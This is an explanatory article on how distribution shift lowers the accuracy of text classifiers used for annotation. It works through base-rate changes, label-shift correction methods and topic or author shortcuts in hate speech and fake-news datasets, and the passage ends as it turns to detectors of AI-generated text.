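# Distribution shift in machine annotation: why classifiers label unfamiliar data less accurately

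## How classifiers are trained, tested and reused to label data

Machine annotation means using a model, called an annotation model, to label data that people would otherwise have to read themselves. Political scientists use it to label speeches by topic, platforms to label posts as abusive or acceptable, and AI developers to label chats as safe or unsafe.

People usually train and test an annotation model on one collection of texts, the source data, and then use it to label another, the target data. Distribution shift is any difference between the two in how inputs and labels occur together. Under a shift, the model's test accuracy may not hold on the target data. Users can't detect this from the output alone, because wrong labels look just like right ones.

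Take a research team that wants to know how much of the discussion under newspaper articles is toxic. The team has two million news comments, far too many to read. It also has posts from a social network, so it trains a toxicity classifier on those and plans to run it on the comments. (The team and its numbers are invented.)

### Codebook and human labels

The team starts with a codebook, the written rules that define each label, and for toxicity it can use an existing one. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a page about Google's toxicity-scoring service, defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" of the kind that makes people leave a conversation. The rater instructions in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) split this into levels. A "very toxic" comment is very likely to make a user leave, and a "toxic" comment is somewhat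 likely to.

Definitions like these leave plenty of room for judgement, sometimes on purpose. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) documents a toxicity task whose designers each labelled 50 items before settling the wording. They then kept the definition somewhat open and told the annotators to expect disagreement.

Several people label each post, and a rule combines their votes into one gold label, which the team treats as the correct answer when scoring the model. In Civil Comments, a large archive of news comments, most comments have four raters. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, count one of these comments as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic, so two votes out of four are enough. Other projects have two coders label the same items and then settle the disagreements, as *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) did with 240 chatbot outputs.

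Gold labels are still human judgements. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out that two trained coders will produce different labels from the same codebook, and that one coder would probably label some texts differently a year later.

### The model and its threshold

The team now has 10,000 posts with gold labels. It shuffles them and sets aside 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development (choosing settings) and 1,000 for the final test. It can then build its annotation model in one of three ways.

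A fine-tuned classifier starts from a language model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. The team adds an output layer for the toxicity label and adjusts the model's weights so that its outputs fit the gold labels of the training posts as closely as possible. These posts are labelled by hand, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that fine-tuning datasets typically need to be large.

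A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. The team runs each post through the model, records the activations and trains the probe to predict the gold labels from them, without changing the language model's weights. The probe is often a logistic regression, as in the probing tasks in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020).

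A prompted language model needs no training on the labelled posts. The team writes an instruction that contains the codebook's definition, perhaps adds a few labelled examples, and reads the label off the model's reply. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) reports that social scientists have been moving from custom classifiers to this method. The same prompt can return different labels on different runs. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera treat this as a reason to repeat the task and report the spread of scores. The team still needs gold labels, because it has no other way to tell a good prompt from a bad one. The posts it uses to check the prompt are then its source data.

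Most of these models can produce a score, for example a number between 0 and 1, but the team needs a yes or no. The threshold is the score above which a post counts as toxic. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) compares several ways to set it: keeping the software's default, tuning it for the best F1 (defined below), or choosing the value at which the model assigns a label as often as the annotators did. In each case, the team makes the choice on source data, then uses the same threshold on the news comments unless somebody resets it.

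### Scoring the held-out posts

The team runs the finished model on the 1,000 test posts and compares its output with the gold labels.

| | Model: toxic | Model: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label: toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Gold label: not toxic | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The 80 are true positives, the 20 false negatives, the 40 false positives and the 860 true negatives. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. That sounds better than it is, because a model that never flagged anything would score 90%. The other measures pull the errors apart:

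- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that are truly toxic: 80/120, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of toxic posts that the model flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of non-toxic posts that the model flags: 40/900, or 4.4%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). Here it is 0.73.

Precision depends on both the model and the share of toxic posts in the test set, so F1 does too. F1 also doesn't show whether a model flags too many posts or too few. This model flags 120 posts when only 100 are toxic, so counting its flags overstates the number of toxic posts by a fifth. A model with 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 40 false negatives would have the same F1 but would understate the number of toxic posts.

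Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes it as the metric of choice in many tasks. Here, the easy "not toxic" class has an F1 of 0.97, which raises macro-F1 a good deal, to 0.85.

All of these numbers depend on the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic post. The test set contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic post. In 80 × 860 = 68,800 of them, the toxic post is above the threshold and the non-toxic post is below it. In 20 × 40 = 800, the reverse is true. In the remaining 20,400 pairs, both posts are on the same side of the threshold, so we need their scores to tell which is higher. The table is therefore compatible with any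 AUROC from 0.76 to 0.99, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that the threshold is well chosen.

A model is well calibrated if its scores match the true share of toxic posts, so that about 70% of the posts it scores at 0.7 are toxic. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups posts by score, finds the gap between the average score and the true share of toxic posts in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose the 120 flagged posts have an average score of 0.85 and a true share of 0.67, while the other 880 have an average score of 0.05 and a true share of 0.02. With just these two groups, ECE is about 0.05. This is much smaller than the 0.18 gap among the flagged posts because most posts are in the low-scoring group.

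The same table can measure agreement between annotators. If a second person's labels replace the model's, the two people agree on 94% of posts. Much of this agreement would occur by chance, since both label most posts harmless. If one person labels 10% of posts toxic and the other 12%, independently of each other, they will agree on 0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90 × 0.88 = 80.4% of them. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.94 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.69. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

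### What a held-out test estimates

The team would like to read the table as a forecast for the news comments. To see why it can't, write x for a text, y for its correct label and p(x, y) for the probability of drawing that text with that label. The model is a rule f that assigns a label f(x) to each text. Its error rate on a body of data is

error = Σ p(x, y) · [f(x) ≠ y],

where the bracket equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The same fixed model therefore has one error rate for each distribution p. It can label every individual text exactly as it did before and still have a higher error rate, simply because the texts that it gets wrong have become more common.

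A random split draws the test posts from the same collection as the training posts. Machine learning researchers call data "independent and identically distributed" (IID) when every example is a separate draw from one distribution. *Experimental Design for Bathymetry Editing* (2020), a paper on cleaning up sea-floor measurements, explains that under this assumption the error on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the true error. The true error here is the error on the source distribution. The test set could not include news comments, so the estimate is informative about them only insofar as they resemble social media posts.

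Testing on more social media posts would make the recall estimate for those posts more precise, but it would not show how well the classifier labels news comments. With a recall of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for 100 toxic posts and about 2.5 for 1,000. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a tutorial with mostly medical examples, makes the general point that an estimate can be stable and still target the wrong task. In the tutorial's terms, the team has done an internal validation, which rearranges one dataset. It would need an external validation, on data from the new setting, and somebody would have to label a sample of the news comments to do one.

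A random split can give misleading results even within the social network. Suppose the 10,000 posts come from 300 people. Shuffling puts posts by the same person in both the training set and the test set, so the test doesn't measure how well the model labels posts by new authors. Baygin and colleagues describe the same problem with recordings of brain activity. If 600 short segments come from 30 people, they still provide only 30 independent cases for a claim about new people. They recommend first deciding what will be new when the model is used (a post, an author or a whole website), then holding out complete units of that type for testing.

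Nobody disputes this reasoning, but a random split is convenient, and a team often has only one labelled corpus. Søgaard and colleagues point out that users expect a system to work on more than the corpus its developers happened to annotate.

### How the new data can differ

The joint distribution can be written in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y).

The first form combines the probability of a text with the probability of each label given that text. The second combines the probability of a label with the probability of each text given that label. Both forms always hold. They are useful because a shift may leave one of these probabilities unchanged, and the standard definitions of shift depend on which one.

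**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y | x), so the mix of texts changes while any given text would still get the same label. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, use the example of Twitter, which doubled its length limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. A classifier trained before the change would then have to label longer posts, although length by itself does not alter what a post expresses. This shift would not make a perfect model less accurate, but a real model may have fitted long posts badly because its training data contained few of them, and its overall accuracy then falls once long posts are common.

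**Label shift** changes p(y) but not p(x | y). The classes become more or less common, but each looks the same as before. Researchers often create this shift themselves. For example, if only 2% of posts on the social network are toxic, the team might add randomly chosen toxic posts to its sample until they make up 10%, so that the model has enough to learn from. Toxic posts are then overrepresented in the sample, but they still look like toxic posts on the network.

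Label shift also changes p(y | x). Suppose that the word "idiot" appears in 10% of toxic posts and 2% of the others. A post with that word has a 36% probability of being toxic in the team's sample but only 9% on the network as a whole, even though people would label each post the same way in both. This is why, as González and colleagues note, a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two datasets that differ by a label shift.

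**Concept shift** changes the correct label for the same text. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the example of "queer", which some speakers use as a slur and others have reclaimed for themselves, so the same sentence may be toxic in one community and harmless in another. A new codebook can also change the correct label immediately. Concept shift also changes p(y | x), but adjusting for class frequencies cannot correct for it.

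The names vary between authors. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift" as other terms for label shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what most of the literature calls concept shift, so the symbols are a safer guide than the names.

Real shifts usually combine these types. Newspaper readers write about different subjects than users of the social network, they may be ruder or more polite on average, and the newspaper's moderators may apply a different standard. If a covariate shift follows a label shift, or the reverse, the ratio of the new joint distribution to the old one is a function of x times a function of y. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) treats this as a type of shift in its own right. If there is also a concept shift, the ratio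 may no longer factor this way.

The team also cannot tell which shift it has by looking at the news comments, because data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*. Suppose "idiot" appears in 5.6% of the comments, twice the 2.8% in the team's sample, and the team has no other evidence. If this is a label shift, the arithmetic gives a toxic share of 45%, up from 10% in the sample. If it is a covariate shift, a text with the word is as likely to be toxic as before, and the toxic share has risen only to 11%.

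## When the share of positive cases changes

Suppose the news comments differ from the social media posts only by a label shift that makes toxic texts rarer. The classifier's error rate within each class stays the same, but most of the texts it flags can now be non-toxic.

### Base rate arithmetic

Write b for the base rate (the true share of positive cases), r for recall and FPR for the false positive rate. Of all texts, a share b · r are positive and flagged, and a share (1 − b) · FPR are negative and flagged. Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

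precision = b · r / (b · r + (1 − b) · FPR)

Recall and the false positive rate each describe a single class, so a pure label shift leaves them alone. Precision mixes the classes and moves with b. Take a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 texts at two base rates:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive texts | 3,000 | 300 |
| True positives | 2,400 | 240 |
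| False positives | 350 | 485 |
| Precision | 87% | 33% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 94.6% |

The model is the same in both columns. At 3%, two out of three flags are wrong, and counting flags gives 725 positive texts when there are 300. Accuracy still rises, because the model labels negative texts more accurately and they now make up a larger share of the data. To regain 87% precision at the lower base rate, the model would need a false positive rate of about 0.36%.

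Drops of this size are normal for hate speech, because researchers build datasets in which it is far more common than in everyday posts. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports a hateful share of 31% in English hate speech datasets and 0.16% in Nigerian tweets. In *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, and no language or country reached 2%. If 0.7% of tweets were hateful, the classifier in the table would have a precision of 10%.

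### Why the threshold fails while AUROC stays high

A threshold tuned on source data depends on the source base rate. Suppose the scores are well calibrated at a base rate of 30%, and the team flags every post that scores above 0.5, meaning every post that is more likely toxic than not. At a base rate of 3%, the odds that a random post is toxic fall from 3:7 to 3:97, a factor of about 14. The odds for each post fall by the same factor, so only 7% of the posts that score 0.5 are now toxic. To flag only posts that are more likely toxic than not, the team would have to raise the threshold to 0.93. A threshold tuned for the best F1 also becomes outdated, because F1 depends on precision.

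AUROC does not reflect this because it only compares random positives with random negatives. Its meaning therefore does not depend on class balance, as *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out. This makes AUROC good for comparing rankings across datasets but useless for judging how many flags are wrong.

Average precision is more sensitive to the share of positive cases than AUROC is. It is calculated by ranking the texts from highest score to lowest, measuring the precision of the list down to each true positive, and averaging these values. A random ranking scores the share of positive texts. In a simulation with a rare positive class, *Metrics reloaded* (2022) shows a model with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

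Average precision depends on the base rate, so a fall in it is not entirely due to the model. Tonneau and colleagues report an average of 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on their random tweets, and the change in base rate explains only part of that gap. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful, which outnumber hateful ones by between 2.5 and 19 to 1, made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The false positive rate therefore depends on what the negative class contains, as well as on the model.

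### An audit of a fake news corpus

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) tried to separate these effects for the widely used "Fake and Real News" dataset. Published classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on this corpus, which contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 "fake" articles (the positive class) from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma mostly used four simple linear classifiers on weighted counts of words and word pairs, so that a high score would indicate an easy corpus rather than a sophisticated model.

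The corpus was easy to classify for reasons unrelated to whether the articles were true. A classifier that saw only the subject field, and none of the text, reached an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles share no subject labels. The agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Unless someone removes duplicates first, 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set.

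Verma removed all three cues, and the F1 of a logistic regression fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining cues came from house style: "said" and the names of weekdays point to real articles, while "video" and "getty" (from image credits) point to fake ones. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926, and training on 543 articles was enough to reach an F1 of 0.933.

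Verma then split the cleaned corpus in three ways and retrained the models for each. The topic split trains on one set of subject labels, mainly US politics, and tests on another, mainly world news. The time split trains on earlier articles and tests on later ones. These are the results for the linear model with the best validation score:

| | Random split | Topic split | Time split |
|---|---|---|---|
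| Share of fake articles in test set | 0.461 | 0.119 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 0.993 | 0.701 | 0.967 |
| Recall | 0.988 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| F1 at the best possible threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9809 |
| F1 with the base rate matched to 0.461 | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| AUROC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 0.9993 |

F1 falls by 18.4 points under the topic split. Randomly removing real articles until the share of positive cases returns to 0.461 recovers most of the loss. Choosing the best threshold recovers less and requires labels from the target data. Verma attributes most of the drop to the share of positive cases and the threshold, and treats the 5.2-point fall in average precision as the actual loss of ranking ability.

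The low base rate alone does not explain most of the topic split's drop in F1, because the time split has an even lower base rate and keeps an F1 of 0.977. The topic split also has a much higher false positive rate, which works out to about 5.5%, compared with 0.6% in the random split and 0.4% in the time split. In the random split, the model raises 0.7 false flags for every 100 correct ones. The topic split's base rate alone would raise this to about 4, and its error rates alone to about 7. Together they raise it to 43, because the two effects multiply. Matching the base rate looks like a good repair because it removes one of these effects, but the higher error rates remain.

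The time split can also serve as a rough control because its base rate is almost the same as the topic split's. At the best threshold for each, F1 is 0.981 in the time split and 0.889 in the topic split, so poorer ranking accounts for a loss of about nine points. The badly placed threshold accounts for another eight, and the base rate alone for only about one. Verma wrongly calls average precision immune to the base rate, but the error matters little here because average precision falls by only 0.3 points in the time split.

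Verma attributes the mild time shift to publishers' house style, which stayed stable over the period, so the cues kept working. A split by date, which researchers often recommend as a realistic test, would not have revealed the problem.

Verma also fine-tuned a stronger model, DistilBERT (a small transformer language model), on the same articles, and it did worse. Its F1 was 0.999 in the random split but 0.26 in the topic split, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles. Its AUROC in the topic split was still 0.965, and the best threshold would have given an F1 of 0.80. The validation set came from the training topics, so its F1 of 0.9995 did not reveal the problem. Four more training runs gave similar results. Forecasts of which conversations will turn hostile can fail in a similar way, with F1 falling sharply while the ranking stays partly accurate.

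Ranking accuracy fell to near chance when the corpus changed. On LIAR, a separate set of 1,267 fact-checked political statements, Verma's models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57, and all were less accurate than labeling every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, so this test changes the format as well as the source. The topic split doesn't isolate topic either, because the subject labels also stand in for publisher and time of collection.

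### Correcting the probabilities

If only the base rate has changed and the team knows the new one, the repair is short. By Bayes' rule, the source probability p_s(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p_s(y). Label shift leaves p(x | y) alone, so the team multiplies each class probability by the weight w(y) = p_t(y) / p_s(y), the new share of the class over the old, and rescales the results to sum to 1:

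p_t(y | x) = w(y) · p_s(y | x) / Σ w(y′) · p_s(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all classes y′. For a fall from 30% to 3%, the weights are 0.1 for toxic and 0.97/0.70 = 1.386 for harmless. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.139), or 0.39.

The formula assumes that the scores were well calibrated on the source data. With two classes, it keeps the posts in the same order, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold and can't improve a poor ranking.

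Even a justified correction can reduce recall. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) corrected image classifiers under extreme simulated label shifts. Accuracy rose slightly, but recall averaged over the classes dropped substantially because the corrected models missed more of the rare classes. A team that wants human moderators to see as many toxic comments as possible may therefore prefer the uncorrected flags.

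### Estimating the new base rate without labels

Usually nobody knows the new base rate. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, recover it from the classifier's own errors, a method they call black-box shift estimation. With the classifier from the first table, it goes like this:

1. Run the classifier on held-out source data and fill in the confusion matrix as shares of all texts. At a base rate of 30%, 0.24 are toxic and flagged, 0.06 toxic and missed, 0.035 harmless and flagged, and 0.665 harmless and passed.
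2. Assume a pure label shift. The prediction depends only on the text, and each class looks the same as before, so the classifier still flags 80% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones.
3. Run it on the unlabelled target data and count the flags. Suppose it flags 7.25%.
4. Find the weights that turn the source counts into the target counts: 0.24 · w(toxic) + 0.035 · w(harmless) = 0.0725, and 0.06 · w(toxic) + 0.665 · w(harmless) = 0.9275.

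The solution is w(toxic) = 0.1 and w(harmless) = 1.386. The new base rate is 0.1 × 30% = 3%, and the weights are the ones the probability correction needs. With more classes there are more equations, and the solution comes from inverting the confusion matrix. For two classes it reduces to

b = (flagged share − FPR) / (r − FPR) = (0.0725 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.03.

González and colleagues use this version under the name "adjusted classify and count". Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to a 1966 paper on screening tests in epidemiology.

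The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it has to flag the two classes at different rates, or the last formula divides by zero. Every class in the target data must also occur in the source data. The estimate gets noisier when the samples are small, the shift is large or the classifier barely separates the classes. It can also be negative. If the classifier had flagged only 4% of the comments, the formula would return −1.3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before using the weights to retrain a model.

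The main alternative is an expectation-maximisation (EM) method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002. It starts from the source base rate, corrects every probability with the formula above, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate settles. It uses more information than a count of flags, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities.

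Zhang and colleagues propose a variant that starts from the class shares among the most confident predictions, then corrects the remaining predictions in order of confidence, using the shares so far. They compared the methods on image data with simulated shifts. In the most extreme setting, with 1,000 validation images and no calibration, the squared error of the estimated weights (in thousandths) was 6.1 for a confusion-matrix method, 19.6 for EM and 17.7 for the new variant. After a calibration step that also corrects for class bias, the error rose to 7.4 for the confusion-matrix method but fell to 2.8 for EM and 2.3 for the new variant, so the choice of method depends on how far the team trusts its scores.

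The share of positive cases may also change while the comments come in. Using a longer window of recent comments makes the estimate steadier but less current. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) addresses this setting by updating the estimated class shares over time.

### When the classes themselves look different

Step 2 is the weak point. Suppose the true base rate is 3% and the classifier flags 6% of harmless news comments instead of 5%. It then flags 8.2% of all comments, and the formula gives 4.3%, which is almost half again as high as the true rate.

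González and colleagues measured the error in estimates of the share of positive Amazon reviews, using classifiers that sort the reviews into positive and negative. Under a pure label shift of 50 percentage points, counting the predicted labels missed the true share by about 17 points, adjusted counting by 9 and EM by 3. They then trained on reviews of electronics and tested on reviews of books, keeping the positive share at 50% in both. Although the share had not changed, both corrections increased the error. Plain counting was off by 10.7 points, adjusted counting by 14.7 and EM by 20.0.

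The corrections can still help when the classes change a little. When the share of book reviews rose by 50 points instead of 100, and the positive share went from 50% to 75%, EM was off by 3.1 points and plain counting by 9.3. *RLSbench* (2023), a large benchmark of such mixed shifts, reports consistent gains from label shift adjustments, but finds that how well the class shares can be estimated depends on how the classes' appearance changes. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* extends EM to combinations of covariate and label shift.

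Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, bounds the squared error of the maximum likelihood estimate, which EM can compute, when some texts are foreign, meaning they fit none of the known classes. One term of the bound shrinks as the sample grows, and the other equals the share of foreign texts. With two classes and two million comments, the second term exceeds the first once roughly 30 comments are foreign. This is only an upper bound on the error, but in a collection that large, more data of the same kind would do little to tighten it.

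Verma's fake news audit did not estimate base rates, but its published figures are enough to calculate what the two-class formula would return with the error rates from the random split. In the time split, the linear model flags 11.5% of the articles, the formula returns 11.2%, and the true share is 11.3%. In the topic split, the model flags 16.1%, the formula returns 15.8%, and the true share is 11.9%. DistilBERT flags 80% of the articles in the topic split, and the formula returns 80%. Both models are almost perfect on source data, so the formula barely changes the share they flag.

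Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that needs no target labels. It weights the source texts by the estimated w(y) and compares them with the target texts on features other than the predicted label. A difference larger than sampling error rules out a pure label shift, but a match doesn't prove one, since a covariate shift can produce the same texts.

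## When a model relies on features of one source or topic

The corrections for a changed base rate assume that toxic news comments look just like toxic social media posts, which is rarely quite true. How much this difference reduces accuracy depends on which features the classifier uses to tell the classes apart.

Training rewards any feature that helps a model fit the source data, even if it is unrelated to the label's meaning. Insults help a toxicity classifier, but a topic word, one author's favourite phrase or a formatting habit can help too. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only because of how the source data came about, such as the news agency's name in the fake news corpus.

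Training also doesn't constrain how a model labels kinds of text that are missing from its training data. Two classifiers trained on social media posts can agree on every post and disagree about gardening comments, because no error on a gardening comment changed their weights. Both still return a score for such a comment, and that score can be close to 0 or 1 because nothing in their training keeps it near 0.5.

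### How a topic word comes to predict abuse

Suppose the word "football" appears in 1% of posts on the social network, whether they are toxic or not, so it is useless for recognising toxicity. The team wants 9,000 harmless posts and 1,000 toxic ones. It draws the harmless posts at random, and 90 of them contain the word. Toxic posts are rare, so random sampling turns up only 500, of which 5 contain the word. The team takes the other 500 from threads about a women's football match that attracted a lot of abuse, and 395 of those contain it. (These numbers are invented too.)

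In the finished collection, "football" appears in 400 toxic posts and 90 harmless ones, so a post with the word has an 82% chance of being toxic. Suppose that 60% of toxic posts and 2% of harmless posts contain an insult, whether or not the post also contains "football". The team tests two rules on its own posts and on 10,000 news comments. One rule flags insults, and the other flags both insults and mentions of football. The base rate is still 10% in the news comments, but the newspaper has a sports section, so "football" appears in 5% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones.

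| | Posts: insult | Posts: insult or "football" | Comments: insult | Comments: insult or "football" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 600 | 760 | 600 | 620 |
| False positives | 180 | 268 | 180 | 621 |
| All errors | 580 | 508 | 580 | 1,001 |
| Precision | 77% | 74% | 77% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Training favours the football rule because that rule makes fewer errors on the posts. It also does better on a held-out test, because a random split gives the test set the same surplus of abusive football posts. On the news comments, however, the football rule makes over 70% more errors than the plain rule. Collecting more posts in the same way would only make the team more confident in the wrong rule.

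This is a covariate shift because the correct label for each text has not changed, although the link between one word and the label has. The base rate is still 10%, but the two-class formula would estimate that 13% of the comments are toxic.

### Hate speech datasets

Researchers have studied this problem longest in hate speech detection, usually by training a classifier on one labelled dataset and testing it on another (cross-dataset testing). Yin and Zubiaga (2021) reviewed these tests in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. Two types of neural network that predate BERT lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 on a different Twitter dataset. Fine-tuned BERT models lost between 2 and 30 points, depending on the pair of datasets. Simpler models, such as logistic regression on short character sequences, also did worse on new datasets.

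Some of this loss comes from differing definitions of hate speech, but much of it comes from how people collected the posts. Hate speech is so rare in random samples that, according to Yin and Zubiaga, the creators of every social media dataset in the field had raised its share, mostly by searching for keywords or following users who had posted hate before.

The toy example closely follows a real case. The most widely used dataset of the time contained about 16,000 tweets labelled as sexist, racist or neither. Waseem and Hovy built it by searching Twitter for terms likely to occur alongside abuse, and many of the tweets they found were about women as football commentators. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) ranked the words in this dataset by how strongly they were associated with abuse. The top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer".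 In a Twitter dataset that was close to a random sample, the top words were slurs and swear words.

Wiegand and colleagues then trained a simple text classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so the classifier's precision was no higher than about 7%. When they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and retrained the classifier, its F1 on held-out tweets fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. These drops understate the problem, because the researchers only looked for topic words among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

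The same dataset had a second shortcut. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) found that two users had written 65% of its hateful tweets. They calculated that a rule that only recognised these two accounts would reach a macro-F1 of 0.87.

Two neural classifiers had published F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.94 on this data. In both cases, information from the test tweets had leaked into training. After Arango and colleagues fixed this, macro-F1 was 0.73 and 0.80. When they then split the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets, macro-F1 fell to 0.44 and 0.35, and the models found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. A different mix of classes in the new test sets can't explain such low recall.

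Arango and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset. They kept at most 250 tweets per user in each class and added hateful tweets from another collection. Before the repair, the two models had an F1 of 0.21 and 0.22 for the hateful class on a third dataset, SemEval 2019. Afterwards they had 0.53 and 0.62, although they were trained on half as many tweets.

The repaired models improved mostly by flagging far more tweets. Their recall rose from about 13% to 64% and 87%, while their precision fell below 50%. Hateful tweets make up 42% of the SemEval data, so a rule that flags every tweet has an F1 of 0.59. Macro-F1, which also counts the harmless class, rose only from 0.47 to 0.52 and 0.54. Limiting the number of tweets per author probably helped, but it did not produce a classifier accurate enough to use on the new data.

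### Results with newer models

Models trained on more text before fine-tuning tend to transfer better. *Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (Jin, Wanner and colleagues, 2023) summarises a 2021 experiment with 1,698 classifiers, in which transformer models such as BERT were the most likely to work on other datasets.

In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, to detect implicit hate speech. Most of these models derive from large language models. Implicit hate speech uses sarcasm, stereotypes or coded terms instead of slurs, so a classifier has few obvious words to go on. Compared with earlier methods, the largest gain in macro-F1 was 1.1 points on held-out data from the same dataset and 20.35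 points on other datasets. A team that compared the old and new methods only on a random split would therefore have seen almost no difference between them.

Newer studies still find large losses. *HateBench* (2025) tested existing detectors on several datasets. One version of Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, was trained only on Wikipedia comments. It had an F1 of 0.905 on its validation set but scored much lower on datasets from other sources. Detectors trained on several datasets generally lost less performance. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, a language-specific BERT model did well on benchmark data but much worse on implicit hate speech with sarcasm or emojis.

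Fine-tuning can make a capable model worse at labeling unfamiliar data. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compared a language model fine-tuned on English hate speech data with the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was worse at classifying hate speech in other languages, and it did especially badly on slurs, which differ between languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each English dataset remained competitive. Longer training may have replaced general features with ones that only work in English.

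More varied training data should help if the problem is a narrow source. *PersonaHate* (2026) generated synthetic training data by having a language model write in the voices of many different personas. The best classifiers trained on this data had an F1 above 0.70 on three of four benchmarks, even though the benchmarks come from different sources and use different labels. These results are fairly steady for cross-dataset tests, but they cover only the best models.

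It is hard to say how much of a cross-dataset loss comes from shortcuts. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to split the loss into a dataset effect and a language effect. They trained a multilingual BERT model on OLID, an English dataset, and tested it on MLMA, which has posts in English, French and Arabic. The dataset effect is the loss on the English posts, where the language stays the same, and the language effect is any further loss on the French or Arabic posts. The dataset effect was much larger.

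But the dataset effect includes several kinds of shift. The two classes in OLID are in a ratio of about 2 to 1, while only 12% of the English posts in MLMA are not offensive. The datasets also use different labels, so Ren and colleagues counted every MLMA post as offensive unless its only label was "normal". The language effect also includes a shift in class balance, because the share of non-offensive posts rises to 20% in French and 27% in Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that the class balance of the target data mattered more than the distance between languages.

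They also trained the OLID model further on up to 500 target posts, which made it better on those posts but worse on OLID. Training on both datasets together lowered macro-F1 by 3.2 to 4.1 points on OLID and raised it by 8.1 to 42.6 points on the multilingual data. The drop on OLID was four to nine times greater when the further training used only the small target sample. Worse performance on OLID matters to a team that wants to label both sources with one model, but not to one that only needs labels for the news comments.

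### Detectors of AI-generated text

Classifiers that label text as human-written or machine-generated face a similar problem. Their source data covers certain kinds of writing, called domains, and certain language models, called generators. Users then apply the classifiers to essays, reviews and articles of all kinds.

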